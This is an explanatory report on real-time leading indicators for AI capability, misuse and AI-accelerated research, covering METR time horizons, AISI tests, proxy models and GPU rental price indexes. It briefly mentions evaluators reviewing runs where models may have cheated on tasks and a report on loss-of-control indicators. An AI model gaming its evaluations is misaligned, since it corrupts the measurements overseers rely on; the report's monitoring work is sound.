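# Choosing Real-Time Leading Indicators for AI Capability and Risk Trends

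## Hidden quantities and the faster series used in their place

A leading indicator is a statistic that tends to move before another quantity that people care about more. Economists watch building permits because builders apply for them months before they finish a house. Epidemiologists watch the virus content of sewage because infected people shed virus before they reach a hospital. Leading indicators are also useful in artificial intelligence, where governments, companies and researchers want to know how dangerous AI systems are becoming and how often people misuse them. Direct measurements of these either come out a few times a year or stay inside the companies that hold the data, but the price of renting an AI chip changes daily, and job boards, preprint servers and incident databases gain new entries every week.

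A *target quantity* is the slow or hidden quantity one wants to know, and a *proxy* is an observable series that stands in for it. Three target quantities matter most here: the growth of dangerous capability, the prevalence of misuse, and the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. Each can be measured directly, at least in principle, but direct measurement is expensive and its results come late, for reasons that differ among the three.

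### The growth of dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would help to cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through work with a virus. The direct way to measure one is to give the system the task and score the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several levels of testing. In biology, the easiest test to run is a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with PhDs score about 38%. Harder tasks ask a model to write a full laboratory protocol, and AISI tried some of these protocols in a real laboratory to see whether the scores were valid. The most laborious tests involve human participants. Non-experts who used a frontier model to write a protocol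 for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Nobody can run a study like that every week, and even automatic tests are slow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that evaluating one model takes one to two weeks or more. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its staff choose the software that gives the model its tools, run every task six times, restart whatever breaks, and review runs in which the model may have cheated. Because its capacity is limited, METR skips some models. Its May 2026 listing had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

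Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, can test far more often, but they decide when to publish the results. In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton summarize an interview with Ajeya Cotra of METR, who notes that companies typically announce scores when they release a model. A company could therefore have a much stronger model for months before its published scores changed, so Cotra would like developers to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule.

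A benchmark, meaning a standard set of tasks with a score, also stops tracking progress when it *saturates*, which happens once the best models all score close to the maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a 57-subject exam released in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43% that year, against roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models have scored in the high 80s. MMLU could therefore measure three years of growth but very little after that, however much the models improved.

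### The prevalence of misuse

Prevalence is the share of a population that has some property. For misuse, the population might be all conversations with a chatbot in a given month, and the direct measurement would be to judge a random sample of them and count the cases of misuse. But only the provider holds the conversations, and privacy rules and promises limit what its staff may read. Some users also disguise what they are doing. Models that anyone can download and run on private hardware may have no central log to sample. This gap in measurement matters more as these models improve, and AISI's report puts them only four to eight months behind closed models.

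Because misuse is rare, its rate is hard to estimate by sampling, even for a provider with full access. If one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one case on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, the provider would need around 100 cases, which would mean judging about a million conversations. Automatic classifiers can read that many, but a classifier that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. Providers publish counts of the accounts they ban, but those counts depend on how hard the provider looked as well as on how much misuse there was.

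### The speed-up of AI research by AI

If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, progress could accelerate and dangerous capability could arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Sarma and colleagues at the policy research organization RAND call the degree of this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. It is therefore both a target quantity and a possible early sign of another target quantity, rapid capability gains.

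The speed-up is hard to measure because it compares actual progress with what progress would have been without AI help, which nobody observes. Randomized trials get around this by letting developers use AI on some tasks and not on others. METR ran one in 2025 and found that experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools. A later METR trial suggested that AI tools made developers faster, according to Mogensen and Stockton, though methodological problems limit confidence in it. Trials also take so long that the tools have often changed by the time the results appear.

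The alternative is to investigate from inside a company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

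"Twice as fast" is also easy to misread, because it can describe either progress or researchers. Cotra (2026), who did not take part in the assessment, distinguishes the two in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so labor must rise by the square of the gain, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the figure to about 10 because the easy ideas are found first. Cotra calls this last step very uncertain, and the squaring rests on a deliberately simple model. Still, a company could truthfully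 report a speed-up of 2 or of 10 for the same month, depending on whether it meant overall progress or researchers' labor.

Delay is a problem here too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

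### The slower measurements that serve as yardsticks

To find out whether a proxy works, one needs to compare it with a *reference series*, a slower and more trusted measurement of the target. There are three main kinds of reference series for capability.

The best known of these faster series is the *task time horizon*. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating an AI model's chance of success to that human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a November article in MIT Technology Review, gives four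 months.

*Government capability tests* cover hazards that companies and academics cannot always test openly. AISI estimates that the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete unaided doubles roughly every eight months, and that it rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Its trend report includes no models released after October 2025, so the estimate predates the current generation.

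A *composite capability index* combines many benchmarks on one scale, so it remains usable when any single benchmark saturates. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps an internal version called AECI. METR's central measurement at Anthropic used AECI. Bot Mutiny reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

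Even the more trusted series is uncertain for long tasks. METR's enlarged suite of 228 tasks (2026) included 31 that were eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. These limits make estimates for the most capable models imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and since May METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. METR's newest results, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America. In one, models had to design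 new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But a steady growth rate may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range,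 difficulty rises fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time, so the problem affects older models more than recent ones.

Time horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from capability index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work. The time horizon is still a reasonable measure of what models can do on clean technical problems, but it probably overstates how much real research they can take over.

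### Leading, coincident and lagging series

The vocabulary for fast and slow series comes from the study of business cycles. In 1937, as the American economy slid back into recession, the US Treasury asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would show that a recovery had begun. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns compared several hundred economic series with the dates of past recoveries and in 1938 published a list of the 21 most trustworthy. Their colleague Geoffrey Moore later extended the work to downturns and sorted the series by timing. A *leading* indicator turns before the economy does, as building permits tend to. A *coincident* indicator, such as industrial production, turns with it, and a *lagging* one, such as the average length of unemployment, turns after it.

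A series leads or lags only relative to another series, so calling one "a leading indicator" is incomplete without naming the target. A published benchmark score lags the growth of capability, because the developer had the model before it announced the score. The same score may lead misuse, because most criminals cannot use a model until its release.

Burns and Mitchell also had dates for the many times the economy had turned up or down, and could check a candidate indicator against them. Measured AI capability has so far only gone up, so there are very few turning points to use for this check.

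*Nowcasting* is a related but more modest technique that estimates the present value of a quantity whose official or complete figure arrives later. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's economic output about a month after the quarter ends, and until then forecasters estimate it from monthly data on production, employment and spending. A nowcast can use a coincident series instead of a leading one, as long as the series comes out sooner than the figure it stands in for. Even an estimate of the present would be useful for AI, where the official figure may be months away or secret.

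### The case for watching more often

Sarma and colleagues make the most direct argument for faster series. They argue that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, annual assessments will come too slowly to inform decisions. (Language models drafted most of the text of their report, and RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.) At the doubling times given above, the time horizon grows a little more than threefold between annual reports if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

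Their condition has become more plausible since they wrote. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They changed their forecast within days of METR's assessment of Anthropic, largely because of it. If they are right, an annual review would appear once, perhaps twice, before the event it was meant to warn about. Even under much more cautious forecasts, a yearly review would still become badly out of date. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March Cotra thought this was much too conservative.

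Sarma and colleagues propose that monitoring should resemble quantitative finance more than traditional technology forecasting. A portfolio of statistical models, none trusted alone, would take in many frequent signals, including spending on computing, benchmark results, hiring and investment plans, and the mood of technical communities. Human analysts would adjust the output using their knowledge of the context. The system should be able to detect sudden breaks as well as extend trends.

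There are two reasons to be careful with the proposal. First, Sarma and colleagues think frontier developers are best placed to run such a system, because the most informative data on automated research are proprietary. They expect outsiders' attempts to infer the same information from indirect signals to be "far less reliable." Second, predictions in finance are easier to check. A trading firm learns within days, often within minutes, whether its model predicted a price correctly, and can drop a signal that has stopped working. Someone who estimates misuse from usage data may wait months for a figure to check the estimate against, or never get one.

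## What makes one series a good proxy for another

A proxy works when its movements depend mainly on the target and not on something else. A simple measurement model makes this precise enough to check:

log *P*(*t*) = *a* + *b* · log *T*(*t* + *k*) + *c* · *Z*(*t*) + *e*(*t*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the proxy's value in month *t*, for example the number of job postings that mention AI, and *T*(*t* + *k*) is the target's value *k* months later. *Z*(*t*) represents other influences on the proxy, such as the general state of the labor market, and *e*(*t*) is random noise that tends to average out over time. The constant *a* sets the proxy's overall level, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly the proxy is linked to the target and to the other influences, respectively.

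Logarithms are convenient because most of these quantities grow by percentages. When the target doubles, the proxy also doubles if *b* is 1, but rises by only 41% if *b* is 0.5. The equation describes a correlation and does not imply that the future causes the present. A proxy can move first because it helps cause the target, as chips help produce capable models, or because both result from an earlier decision.

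To estimate the target, an analyst solves the equation for *T*:

log *T*(*t* + *k*) = [log *P*(*t*) − *a* − *c* · *Z*(*t*) − *e*(*t*)] / *b*

The analyst may observe only *P*. Any error about the other terms carries into the estimate, and dividing by *b* makes that error larger if *b* is below 1.

### Requirements for a good proxy

*Relevance* means that *b* is not near zero. If *b* is 1, a 10% error in the proxy becomes a 10% error in the estimate of the target. If *b* is 0.2, the same error becomes 61%, and if *b* is zero, the proxy contains no information about the target.

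*Lead* means that *k* is positive, and preferably constant. *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) quotes Mitchell and Burns's 1938 ideal of an indicator that always turns three months, or better, six months, before the economy. Real leads vary, and a short record can badly misstate them. The unemployment rate for married men began in 1954 and had covered only two business cycle peaks when Moore and Shiskin wrote. It had turned 19 months before one and 11 months before the other, an average of 15, but longer unemployment series suggested that the usual lead was nearer four. Many AI series are younger than that one was. When the target grows steadily, its value in six months is just today's value times a fixed factor, so a proxy with a six-month lead is indistinguishable from one with no lead and a different *a*.

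*Specificity* means that *c* is small. Counts of AI incidents, for example, depend on how dangerous each use is, but also on exposure (how much people use AI) and reporting propensity (the share of events that someone notices and records). A large *c* is tolerable if the analyst can measure the other influence and adjust for it, as when road safety statistics give deaths per mile driven.

*Precision* means little noise. A change of direction is probably real in a smooth series, but may be just noise in an irregular one. Leading series tend to be noisy. *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) reports that, among 108 American economic series, the leading ones averaged 57 out of 100 for smoothness and the coincident ones 87.

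*Stability* means that *a*, *b* and *c* do not drift, and it may be the hardest requirement to meet in AI. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is one possible proxy for capability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is that better data and methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. On that estimate, *a* keeps falling. An analyst who used last year's *a* would treat two equally large training runs a year apart as equally good, even though matching the later run with the earlier year's methods would take about ten times as much compute. The slope *b* can change too. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as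 efficient with thirty times more compute.

The equation leaves out two practical requirements, timeliness and the cost of manipulation. *Timeliness* is how soon and how often the figures come out. Corporate profits tend to turn before the economy does, and economists have long given them a major role in business cycles. But the US Commerce Department dropped them from its leading index in the 1970s because the figures were quarterly, late and repeatedly revised. The *cost of manipulation* is what someone would have to spend or give up to move the proxy without moving the target. A company can post or withdraw a job advertisement for almost nothing, but it is very unlikely to build a data center just to mislead observers.

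Business cycle economists reached a similar list through experience. Moore and Shiskin scored 122 series on six criteria: economic significance, statistical adequacy, conformity to past cycles, consistent timing, smoothness and promptness. None of the six concerns manipulation, which matters more in AI because developers publish many of the figures about themselves. Promptness counted for only a tenth of the total score, which also seems too little for AI. A month's delay matters more for a capability that doubles in four to seven months than for a business cycle that lasts years.

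### Usable lead time

The usable lead time is the lead *k* minus the publication delay and the time needed to tell a real change from noise. Suppose a proxy turns six months before its target. If its figures come out one month late, and it takes three months of data to be confident that the turn is real, the analyst has two months to act. If the figures came out five months late, the analyst would recognize the turn two months after the target had turned. Moore and Shiskin considered a delay of five or six months enough to make an otherwise excellent series nearly useless for this purpose.

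The three months for recognition can be estimated. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, has described a measure called "months for cyclical dominance". It compares the average change in a series' underlying trend with the average change in its irregular part over one month, two months and so on. The trend's change grows with the span, while the irregular change stays about the same, so the trend's change eventually becomes larger. If the trend adds 4% a month and the irregular part typically moves by 10%, this takes three months.

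Smoothing the data also involves a delay. A three-month trailing average cuts independent noise by about 42%, but it describes the middle month, so it is one month old. Cutting the noise to a third requires a nine-month average, which is four months old.

Researchers have directly measured the lead time, *k*, for one AI indicator. Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, usually gain a capability before *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, so their results are a leading indicator of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as preparation time for defenders and puts it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If testing a new closed model took one month, defenders would have 3 to 6 months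 left. Even a carefully measured lead can go out of date within a year, and a defender who had relied on the earlier minimum of six months could have been two months late. AISI also cautions that the current gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

### Inputs, by-products and effects

A good historical fit may be a coincidence, so it helps to know why a proxy should move with its target. Moore and Shiskin even argued that a series without a key role in the business cycle deserves little weight, however good its record. For AI, it is most useful to know where a series sits in the chain of causes. Companies obtain chips and staff, use them to build capable models and release some of those models. People then use the released models, and some of that use causes harm.

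*Inputs*, such as compute, come before capability and can therefore lead it. How far they lead depends on which input one watches. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the time between planning a model and deploying it, according to what the developer must do to get enough chips:

| Main constraint | Investment | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
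| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The indicators with the longest lead times are also the least specific, because several AI companies may share a new chip factory's output, and each can use its chips for training, experiments or serving customers. Lead times also vary. Epoch AI expects them to grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute, yet xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

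*By-products*, such as job postings and preprints, contribute little or nothing to capability themselves. They move with it because the same plans and budgets produce both. Whether they lead depends on whether they reflect a plan or a result. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives an example in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). If a company replaced junior research engineers with research scientists, it might be expecting AI to take over the engineering soon, and hiring would be a leading indicator of automated research. But if automation came quickly, AI could sideline the engineers before the company changed its hiring, and hiring would lag. The sign of *b* could also change, because a growing company hires more engineers until AI can replace them.

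*Effects* of capability, such as usage and incidents, cannot lead it, because people cannot use or misuse a model that does not exist yet. But they can help with nowcasting. A usage series that trails capability by one month but is published immediately would be more current than a capability test that takes three months to publish.

Whether a series leads or lags depends on the target. Compute drives capability, which in turn drives the automation of research, so capability tests can lead automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses them as leading indicators of whether AI could do the work. It also notes that it is unclear how far higher scores translate into productivity, and that most current benchmarks cover software engineering rather than, for instance, the choice of research ideas. CSET regards direct evidence from inside companies, such as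 how much work staff delegate to AI, as more realistic but probably lagging.

Series early in the causal chain generally give more lead time but are less relevant to the target, because more can happen in between. Capability tests come early, but they may give less warning of full automation than that position suggests. CSET arranges research tasks as a ladder: engineering, running experiments, generating ideas, and setting strategy. It knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and expects little evidence of progress there until shortly before AI can do everything. Analysts can measure how quickly models climb the lower rungs, but this is weaker evidence than testing the higher tasks directly.

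### Incidents as a warning of larger harm

Incidents are the hardest series to classify as leading or lagging. An incident enters a database only after a developer has built a model, someone has used it, harm has followed or nearly followed, and someone has reported it. Each step adds delay, so incidents lag capability. But small incidents might come before large ones, so they could still be a leading indicator of risk.

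*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates the risk from misuse by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. These factors offer a way to check whether one series is a good proxy for another. If AI raises one of the first three for both small and large attacks, then small attacks are evidence about large ones.

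Suppose a small attack needs one difficult step to succeed and a large attack needs three, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability. If AI doubles that probability, small attacks become twice as frequent and large attacks eight times as frequent. A rate of 20 small attacks a year would rise to 40, and a rate of one large attack every 80 years would rise to one every 10 years. The increase in small attacks would be clear within a year, but the first large attack would take ten years on average.

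The risk of a large attack rises at the same time as the number of small ones, so small attacks do not lead the *risk*. But they are likely to precede the first large *event*, because they are common enough to count. Since *b* is one third in this example, an analyst who assumed it was 1 would expect large attacks to double when they had increased eightfold.

This argument fails when large harms have different causes from small ones. A state attacking a power grid may have little in common with the criminals behind most online fraud. There have been no recent biological weapons attacks to count, which limits how high the past risk can have been but leaves no series to watch. Murray and colleagues based their estimates on benchmarks because reports of AI incidents are too scarce for robust statistics and may not describe how new models behave. The case for using incidents as an early warning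 therefore rests more on reasoning than on data so far.

Incidents may be more useful as confirmation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes indicators, which are behaviors that would in theory signal a loss of control over AI, from indications, which are documented evidence. An incident is an indication. It comes later than a worrying test result but is harder to dismiss as an artifact of testing.

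### Naming the target

A proxy's relevance, specificity and lead time depend on the target. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines validity as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. A cybersecurity benchmark can be valid in this sense and still be a poor proxy for the number of cyberattacks, which also depends on how many people want to attack and how well others defend themselves. An order for a new chip factory may help forecast computing power five years ahead, but it is useless for estimating misuse next month.

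Even closely related targets can need different values of *k*. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index since January. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months as of October. A defender who used the general figure would expect the danger two or three months too early, and using the cybersecurity figure to forecast general capability would make the forecast equally late. In economics, the lead can also depend on the direction of change. Of the 108 series that Zarnowitz discusses, 17 can't be classed as leading, coincident or lagging. Some of these lead when the economy turns down and lag when it recovers.

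In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. The model turned Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. This result is a late indicator of the most advanced cyber capability, which GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months. But it may well have been an early warning of attacks by people without access to closed models, because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and run it where its developer can't monitor it.

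## Compute rental prices

Gains in AI capability depend on computing power acquired beforehand, and the price of renting that power changes every day. Rental prices are therefore an obvious candidate for a leading indicator, and investors already use them as one. Companies rent GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most AI computing, usually priced per chip per hour. Most price indexes track Nvidia's H100 or its more powerful successor, the B200. The sellers are *hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and *neoclouds*, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in AI chips.

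Nobody can look up the price of a GPU-hour as they would a share price, because buyers and sellers negotiate most rentals in private. In July 2026, the financial index provider CF Benchmarks (2026) wrote that the H100 had no single widely established reference price that was transparent and rules-based. Several companies publish competing indexes, whose prices differ and sometimes move in different directions.

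### How index makers arrive at a price

Prices that providers post online are the easiest to collect. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) uses them to track 17 GPU models, taking the median of each provider's weekly prices in a month and then the median across providers. Posted prices leave out negotiated contracts, and nobody may be paying some of them.

Ornn uses prices from completed rentals instead. It plans to launch futures contracts with the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), and the two companies call Ornn's index the first to use only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). These are *spot* prices, for computing that the buyer uses right away, and most of the market doesn't buy computing this way.

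*The Great GPU Shortage*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the firm's monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers in the contract market. From the answers, SemiAnalysis publishes the 25th to 75th percentile price range for a one-year H100 contract. It checks the answers against transaction data and a few deals it arranges itself. The firm uses a survey because contracts of six months or longer make up most of the rental market, and their prices rarely appear in any public database.

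SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite index, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour, and hyperscalers count for more than neoclouds and marketplaces. If a provider misses an hour, SemiAnalysis carries over its last price for a limited time. It discards prices that jump implausibly. For the H100, it also blends in its survey results, phasing in each new result gradually. These rules stop errors and changes in the list of providers from moving the index, but they may also delay or dampen a real price jump.

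Silicon Data, the fourth large source, publishes daily rental indexes for six GPU models, along with the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which measures what users pay for AI output. Oil traders have long relied on another method, in which reporters at an agency such as Platts collect bids, offers and deals and then judge the price. This method can produce a price on a day with hardly any trades, but the price is only as good as the reporters' judgment.

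Weighting matters because providers charge very different prices for nominally the same chip. On November 5, 2026, Sarı found the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at $2.09 an hour from one provider and $13.78 from another. Suppose three providers charge $2, $3 and $7 an hour and rent out 80%, 15% and 5% of the hours. The median price is $3, the simple average is $4, and the average weighted by hours is $2.40. If the cheapest provider sells out and takes down its listing, the median rises to $5 even though no provider has changed its price.

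### How far the indexes disagree

In the spring of 2026, two measures of the B200's rental price moved in opposite directions. The investor Tunguz reported that Ornn's index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. But *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026), by GPU Markets, a small project that takes the median of posted prices, found an 11.6% drop between mid-March and mid-April. GPU Markets attributed the drop to buyers moving into contracts and leaving less demand for the chips on open offer, which would mean that posted prices fell because the market was tight.

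Ornn's H100 price peaked at $2.94 on May 25 and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. SemiAnalysis's April range for one-year contracts was $2.10 to $2.70, so a buyer willing to commit for a year could pay noticeably less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in October the median of 36 posted rates was 29% higher than an index of completed neocloud rentals.

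The latest disagreement is over how fast the B200's price is rising. In early December, *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news item from 中财网, reported that Ornn's B200 price had risen 40% in three months, from $6.38 to $8.92, while SemiAnalysis had recorded only a modest increase.

| Date in 2026 | Chip | Kind of price | Dollars per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | B200 | Completed rentals (Ornn) | 4.95 | Tunguz |
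| April | B200 | Composite | 3.68 | SemiAnalysis |
| Mid-April | B200 | Posted | 5.88 | GPU Markets |
| May 25 | H100 | Completed rentals (Ornn) | 2.94 | LeoDex |
| October 16 | H100 | Completed rentals | 2.74 | EconoTimes |
| October 12–18 | H100 | Posted | 3.53 | EconoTimes |
| November 21 | H100 | Daily index | 3.10 | Silicon Data |
| November | H100 | Posted | 3.92 | Sarı |
| November 21 | B200 | Daily index | 6.94 | Silicon Data |
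| November | B200 | Posted | 7.99 | Sarı |
| Early December | B200 | Completed rentals (Ornn) | 8.92 | 中财网 |

A constant gap between two indexes would matter little, since it would only change *a*, the constant that sets a proxy's overall level. For the H100, the gap has been fairly steady, with posted prices 29% above completed rentals in October and 26% above Silicon Data's index in November. The B200's gap has been much less stable. In March, Ornn's price was about a third of the posted price, but by December it was higher than November's median posted price. Ornn's index has nearly quadrupled since March, while posted prices appear to have risen by about a fifth. Part of this difference may come from thin trading in a new chip, or from comparing posted prices collected by two different index makers. Still, an alarm based on one of these series could easily have gone off when an alarm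 based on the other did not.

### The same price from different causes

Suppose someone did have a perfect index. A price depends on supply as well as demand, and it takes a little algebra to see how much this matters. Let *p* be the logarithm of the rental price and *q* the logarithm of the number of GPU-hours that people rent. With constant elasticities, the hours that buyers want and the hours that sellers offer are:

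*q* = *d* − *ε* · *p*  (demand)

*q* = *s* + *η* · *p*  (supply)

The elasticity *ε* is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their hours when the price rises 1%, and *η* is the percentage by which sellers increase theirs. Everything else that affects demand, such as better models, goes into *d*. Everything else that affects supply, such as new data centers, goes into *s*. The price settles where the two quantities are equal, so *d* − *ε* · *p* = *s* + *η* · *p*. Solving for *p* and taking changes (written Δ) gives:

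Δ*p* = (Δ*d* − Δ*s*) / (*ε* + *η*)

Suppose the elasticities add up to 0.5. If demand shifts up by 0.30 and supply by 0.10, the log price rises by 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.40, or about 49%. If demand shifts up by 0.10 and supply falls by 0.10, the log price also rises by 0.40. The first case could be a boom in AI use and the second a modest increase in use during a chip shortage, but the price series would be the same in both.

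Counting the hours would separate the two cases. If *ε* is 0.3 and *η* is 0.2, the number of hours rises by about 20% in the first case and falls by 2% in the second. But a price index does not include a count of hours, and the elasticities are uncertain.

Under the formula, the price can also stay the same while AI grows quickly, as it does if demand and supply both double. If supply grows faster than demand, the price falls, which happened for two years. A one-year H100 contract cost $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 by October 2025, a 43% drop in the midpoint. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, it grew roughly tenfold over about the same period, so an analyst using the H100's price as a proxy for capability would have gotten the direction of the trend wrong.

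Some of that fall was specific to the H100. It competes with newer chips that do the same work more cheaply, so its rental price would tend to drop even if demand for computing kept up with supply. Index makers can add newer chips, but then the analyst has to join series for different products, whose prices can move differently. In Tunguz's figures, Ornn's B200 price rose 114% in the spring, while the price of the older H200 rose only about 55%.

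### The price rise of 2025–26

The decline ended in October 2025. From then until March 2026, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. These prices are the midpoints of SemiAnalysis's survey ranges, which were 50 and 70 cents wide, so the rise was about as large as the ordinary spread between buyers' contracts. Most of the rise came after January, when the midpoint was still below $1.80.

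SemiAnalysis credits several kinds of demand. The most visible was for coding agents, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later. Open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 became popular with companies that run models on rented chips, and image and video generators added to demand.

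All of this demand was for models that people could already use, which suggests that the rental price *followed* released capability. Tunguz similarly found that every major model release since September 2025 had come before or at the same time as a jump in the B200's spot price. But major releases are now so frequent that nearly any jump will have one shortly before it, which weakens this evidence. There was a similar short-term pattern earlier, when H200 rents stopped falling and briefly rose after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model. SemiAnalysis still judged in 2025 that H200 rents were declining over the medium and long term.

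Supply problems also pushed rental prices up. By early 2026, some types of computer memory cost four or five times as much as a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some neoclouds delayed or abandoned new data centers as a result. In the formula, a 38% rise in rental prices is a log change of 0.32. If the elasticities add up to 0.5, demand outgrew supply by 0.16 in log terms, or about 17%. If they add up to 1, demand outgrew supply by 38%. We can't tell from either figure how much of the gap came from agents and how much from the delayed or abandoned data centers.

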